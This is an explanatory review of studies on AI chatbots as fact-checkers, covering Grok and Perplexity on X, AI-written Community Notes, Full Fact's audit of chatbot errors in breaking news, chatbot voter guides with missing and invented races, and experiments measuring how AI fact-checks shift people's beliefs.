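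People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Both groups asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research found the same difference in ratings by professional fact-checkers and by crowds of ordinary people.

When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated it true and the other false. Republicans and Democrats tend to ask different bots, so some people on opposite sides of an argument are probably getting opposite verdicts on the same post.

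Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, randomly sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok in all languages from March to May 2025. They classed 17.8% as requests to verify something and 36.6% as requests for information. Renault and colleagues found a lower verification share, 7.6%, probably because the two studies defined a request differently and covered different languages and months. Grok's replies usually reached few people other than the person who asked. In the sample, 76.8% of users appeared only once, but the true share of one-time users must be lower because the sample misses some of frequent users' requests.

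### What an agreement rate of 57.9% means

In the September revision, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

If two professionals agree on only 59% of posts, a third would also score about 59% against them, so this result doesn't mean that Grok was wrong on 42% of the posts. Many posts that people question are vague or partly true, and the rating scale allowed verdicts between "true" and "false", so two careful people can easily choose different verdicts.

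It also doesn't mean that Grok was as accurate as the professionals. In a hypothetical set of 100 posts, 20 are clear-cut and 80 are murky. All the professionals get the clear ones right. On each murky post, half of them choose "mixed", a quarter "true" and a quarter "false". Two professionals picked at random will agree on all 20 clear posts and on 37.5% of the murky ones (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²), which is 30 posts, so their agreement rate is 50%.

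Suppose a bot answers "mixed" on every murky post and gets only half of the clear ones right. It matches a randomly chosen professional on 40 murky posts and ten clear ones, so its agreement rate is also 50%. But it gets ten clear posts wrong that every professional got right. To detect this, researchers would have to report agreement separately for the posts on which the professionals were unanimous.

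The figures are also unstable. The February version used 100 posts, and the professionals agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Grok's replies on X matched the professionals 54.5% of the time, a significantly lower rate, and Perplexity's matched them 57.7% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through the API did about as well as the professionals. The later result, based on 188 posts, has a margin of error of up to seven points, so Grok could be somewhat better or clearly worse than a professional.

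### Grok's answers and Community Notes

X also has Community Notes, which are short corrections that volunteers write on misleading posts. A note appears under a post only if enough contributors who have disagreed about other notes agree that it is helpful. In their October 2026 study, Wack and Warren compared the notes with people's requests to Grok. They collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, then narrowed these to 29,294 posts that were still online and were not replies.

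Contributors had written no note on 84.4% of these posts, and only 3.3% displayed one. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. Its median reply time was 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Bobek and colleagues also found little overlap between the two systems, and most of it came from widely seen posts and requests to verify something.

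Faster fact-checks seem to provide less evidence. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence, so most answers gave readers no source to check.

Community Notes also cannot confirm that a doubted post is true. Contributors can label a post "not misleading" in a note, but X's published code never displays these notes, however highly people rate them. Contributors wrote 2,981 of them on 1,557 of the questioned posts. Of the ratings these notes received, 60.6% were "Helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading.

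Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims. Of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations, 8% were "true". Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, is an exception, with 73.7% of its verdicts "true". Grok judged about half of the posts people questioned to be true, so people may often want to know whether something they doubt is right. Wack and Warren cite experiments in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news, and in which labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate.

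Wack and Warren checked Grok's verdicts by having a Perplexity model judge a sample of the posts. Its judgments matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones, but two models can make the same mistake. Wack and Warren also didn't examine whether anyone believed Grok's answers.

Researchers disagree about whether Grok is replacing Community Notes. Indicator, a news publication, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's launch on X to project what would have happened without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes were all lower than projected. Renault and colleagues also saw a large drop in proposed notes but don't claim that Grok caused it. Bobek and colleagues call Grok a complement to Community Notes, partly because a request to Grok didn't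 predict whether a post would later attract corrections.

Both could be right, because Bobek and colleagues compared individual posts, and a volunteer who lost interest and stopped writing notes altogether wouldn't show up in that comparison. But three months is a short period for projecting a trend, and other changes on X could have contributed to the decline.

### Software that writes the notes

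X has let AI programs write Community Notes since September 2025. Anyone with a verified phone number and email address who isn't already a contributor can build one, and X can't see how it works. An analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, found that eight such accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes shown publicly each day. According to Indicator, AI writers' share of notes rated helpful averaged 11% in December 2025 and reached about 18% in the first weeks of January 2026. People still decide which notes appear, so a bad note appears only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

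Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *GITSEARCH*, describe one way to write better notes. Their system works in three steps:

1. A model lists what is missing from the post and from any unfinished notes on it, such as a vague reference, a contradiction or an unsupported claim. It writes a search query for each gap and scores how much the gap matters.
2. A model with web search looks for evidence on the most important gaps and writes a short article.
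3. Another model turns the article into a note. It can't search, and every link in the note must appear in the article.

One post claimed that Democrats had voted for the government to publish child sexual abuse material. The first step found that the post didn't name the law and that the existing notes contradicted each other. The search then identified the law as the Epstein Files Transparency Act, found that it explicitly prohibits releasing such material, and retrieved the record of the vote.

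The test used 488 posts about US politics from May to September 2025. GitSearch wrote a note for 99% of them, while a system that summarises existing notes could handle only 54%. In 59% of comparisons, human evaluators preferred GitSearch's notes to those of a model that searched without a list of gaps. In 69% of comparisons, they preferred GitSearch's notes to the helpful notes written by volunteers. GitSearch's notes had an average helpfulness rating of 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.36 for the volunteers' notes.

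The test doesn't show how GitSearch would do on X as a whole. Every post in it already had a note that contributors had rated helpful, so the system never had to decide whether a post needed correcting. A program that writes a note for 99% of posts could do harm on a platform where about half of the questioned posts may be true. The researchers also left out posts that depend on images or videos. GitSearch worked on posts that were already old, so it may have been helped by news coverage that appeared after the first hours, when volunteers write their notes.

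### Errors in breaking news

Full Fact (2026) tested what chatbots tell people before a professional fact-check exists. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing their article and again afterwards.

Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months, 33 of them before publication. Of those 33, 27 concerned a picture or video. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. ChatGPT placed a video of a fire in Glasgow on a named street in Tel Aviv and gave a date when an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted it. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) had reported similar problems a year earlier with an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that drew more than 6.8 million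 views on X.

After Full Fact published its articles online, the chatbots often corrected themselves, sometimes citing them. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right the second time. But the chatbots still made six errors after publication. Grok corrected a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

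The audit doesn't give an error rate, because Full Fact didn't report how many questions it asked in total. It also covered only claims that Full Fact had chosen to fact-check. In Wack and Warren's data, only about 5% of the requests to Grok concerned whether an image or video was authentic, so a typical question is probably easier than those in the audit.

Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the models through a developer service, which isn't how most people use them. OpenAI added that the questions linked to posts instead of including the images or videos, which is a fair complaint about a test of visual claims. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and reported that the chatbot on its public website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, and by then the chatbot may have been able to find Full Fact's articles.

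If chatbots are most reliable after a professional fact-checker has published a correction, the closures that Ryan counted could make their answers worse as well.

### Voter guides with missing and invented rows

A voter guide is a small dataset with a row for each race and columns for the office and the candidates. For the *Washington Post* article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six popular chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county before the November elections.

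The chatbots' voter guides had the same kinds of errors that table-building systems make in benchmarks. ChatGPT added a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots left out the address's congressional district in 48% of cases. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports that 22% of the districts they did give were wrong, so only about 41% of the guides had the right district (0.52 × 0.78).

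The 48% that Wilkins's article calls an error rate is an omission rate. A voter who notices a missing district can look it up, but one given the wrong district may research the wrong candidates.

Many of the errors came from websites that had incorrect information and seemed to be partly AI-written. The errors occurred even though OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged partnerships to supply their chatbots with reliable election information. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots also recommended candidates.

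It is unclear how many voters saw such answers. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship that Schaul and Duncan cite, two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. In a late-October Pew Research Center survey that Wilkins cites, the share was 8%. Pew asked about the 2026 election specifically, which may explain some of the gap.

### Do people believe the answers?

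In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that seeing a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Responses to Grok's answers split along party lines when participants knew the source, while responses to Perplexity's did not. An earlier experiment by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that fact-checks from a language model can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

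Average results can hide what happens when the chatbot is wrong. Han, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Detection* (2026) with ED2D, a system in which two teams of four agents debate a claim, one arguing that it is true and the other that it is false. The system retrieves evidence from Wikipedia during the debate, and a panel of judges then picks a side. The judges can't declare a tie, and they have no label for missing evidence.

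Running on GPT-4o, ED2D gave the right verdict on 77.9% of 448 claims that Snopes had checked between January and June 2025. The researchers then recruited 200 people in two groups of 100. The first group saw claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and the second saw claims that it had got wrong. Within each group, 25 people saw only the claim, 25 saw ED2D's debate and verdict, 25 saw the Snopes article, and 25 saw both. Each person judged ten true and ten false claims. The table shows how often they were right:

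| Claims | ED2D's verdict | No explanation | ED2D | Snopes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | right | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| True | right | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| False | wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| True | wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

ED2D improved people's judgments by 14 to 17 points when it was right and worsened them by 17 to 18 points when it was wrong. Han and colleagues call the improvement comparable to that from expert fact-checks, which is a little generous, since Snopes did five to eight points better. When ED2D was wrong, people's belief in false claims rose from 3.80 to 4.44 on a seven-point scale, and they were more willing to share them.

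Showing participants the Snopes article alongside a wrong ED2D debate only partly offset the debate's harm to their accuracy. On false claims, the Snopes article alone raised accuracy by 21.6 points, but the article and the debate together raised it by only 8.4. The wrong debates misled participants even though the researchers had warned them that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable, and had offered bonuses for accurate answers.

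These figures allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. ED2D judged 203 of the 252 false claims correctly, or 80.6%. If it explained every one of them, the expected change in people's accuracy would be:

0.806 × 16.8 − 0.194 × 17.6 = about +10 points

The same calculation for true claims gives about +6 points. ED2D would help on average if it were right on more than about 51% of false claims and 55% of true ones. This assumes readers react the same way outside the experiment, and the numbers are imprecise because each condition had 25 people.

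That is a low bar, but the average is a poor guide to the risk, because everyone who asks about a claim ED2D gets wrong receives a persuasive case for the wrong answer. ED2D may also be least accurate on breaking news, when the most people are asking. Withholding the verdict when the judges are nearly evenly split might help, but Han and colleagues didn't test this.

Reading the debates also seemed to help people judge other claims. Participants from the first group then judged ten new claims without explanations. Those who had seen only claims got 66.9% right, and those who had read ED2D's debates got 75.9%. The paper reports 78.6% for Snopes readers, though its separate figures for true and false claims average 81.6%. Han and colleagues didn't give this test to the people who had read wrong debates, so the experiment can't show whether a bad explanation also makes people worse at judging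 other claims.
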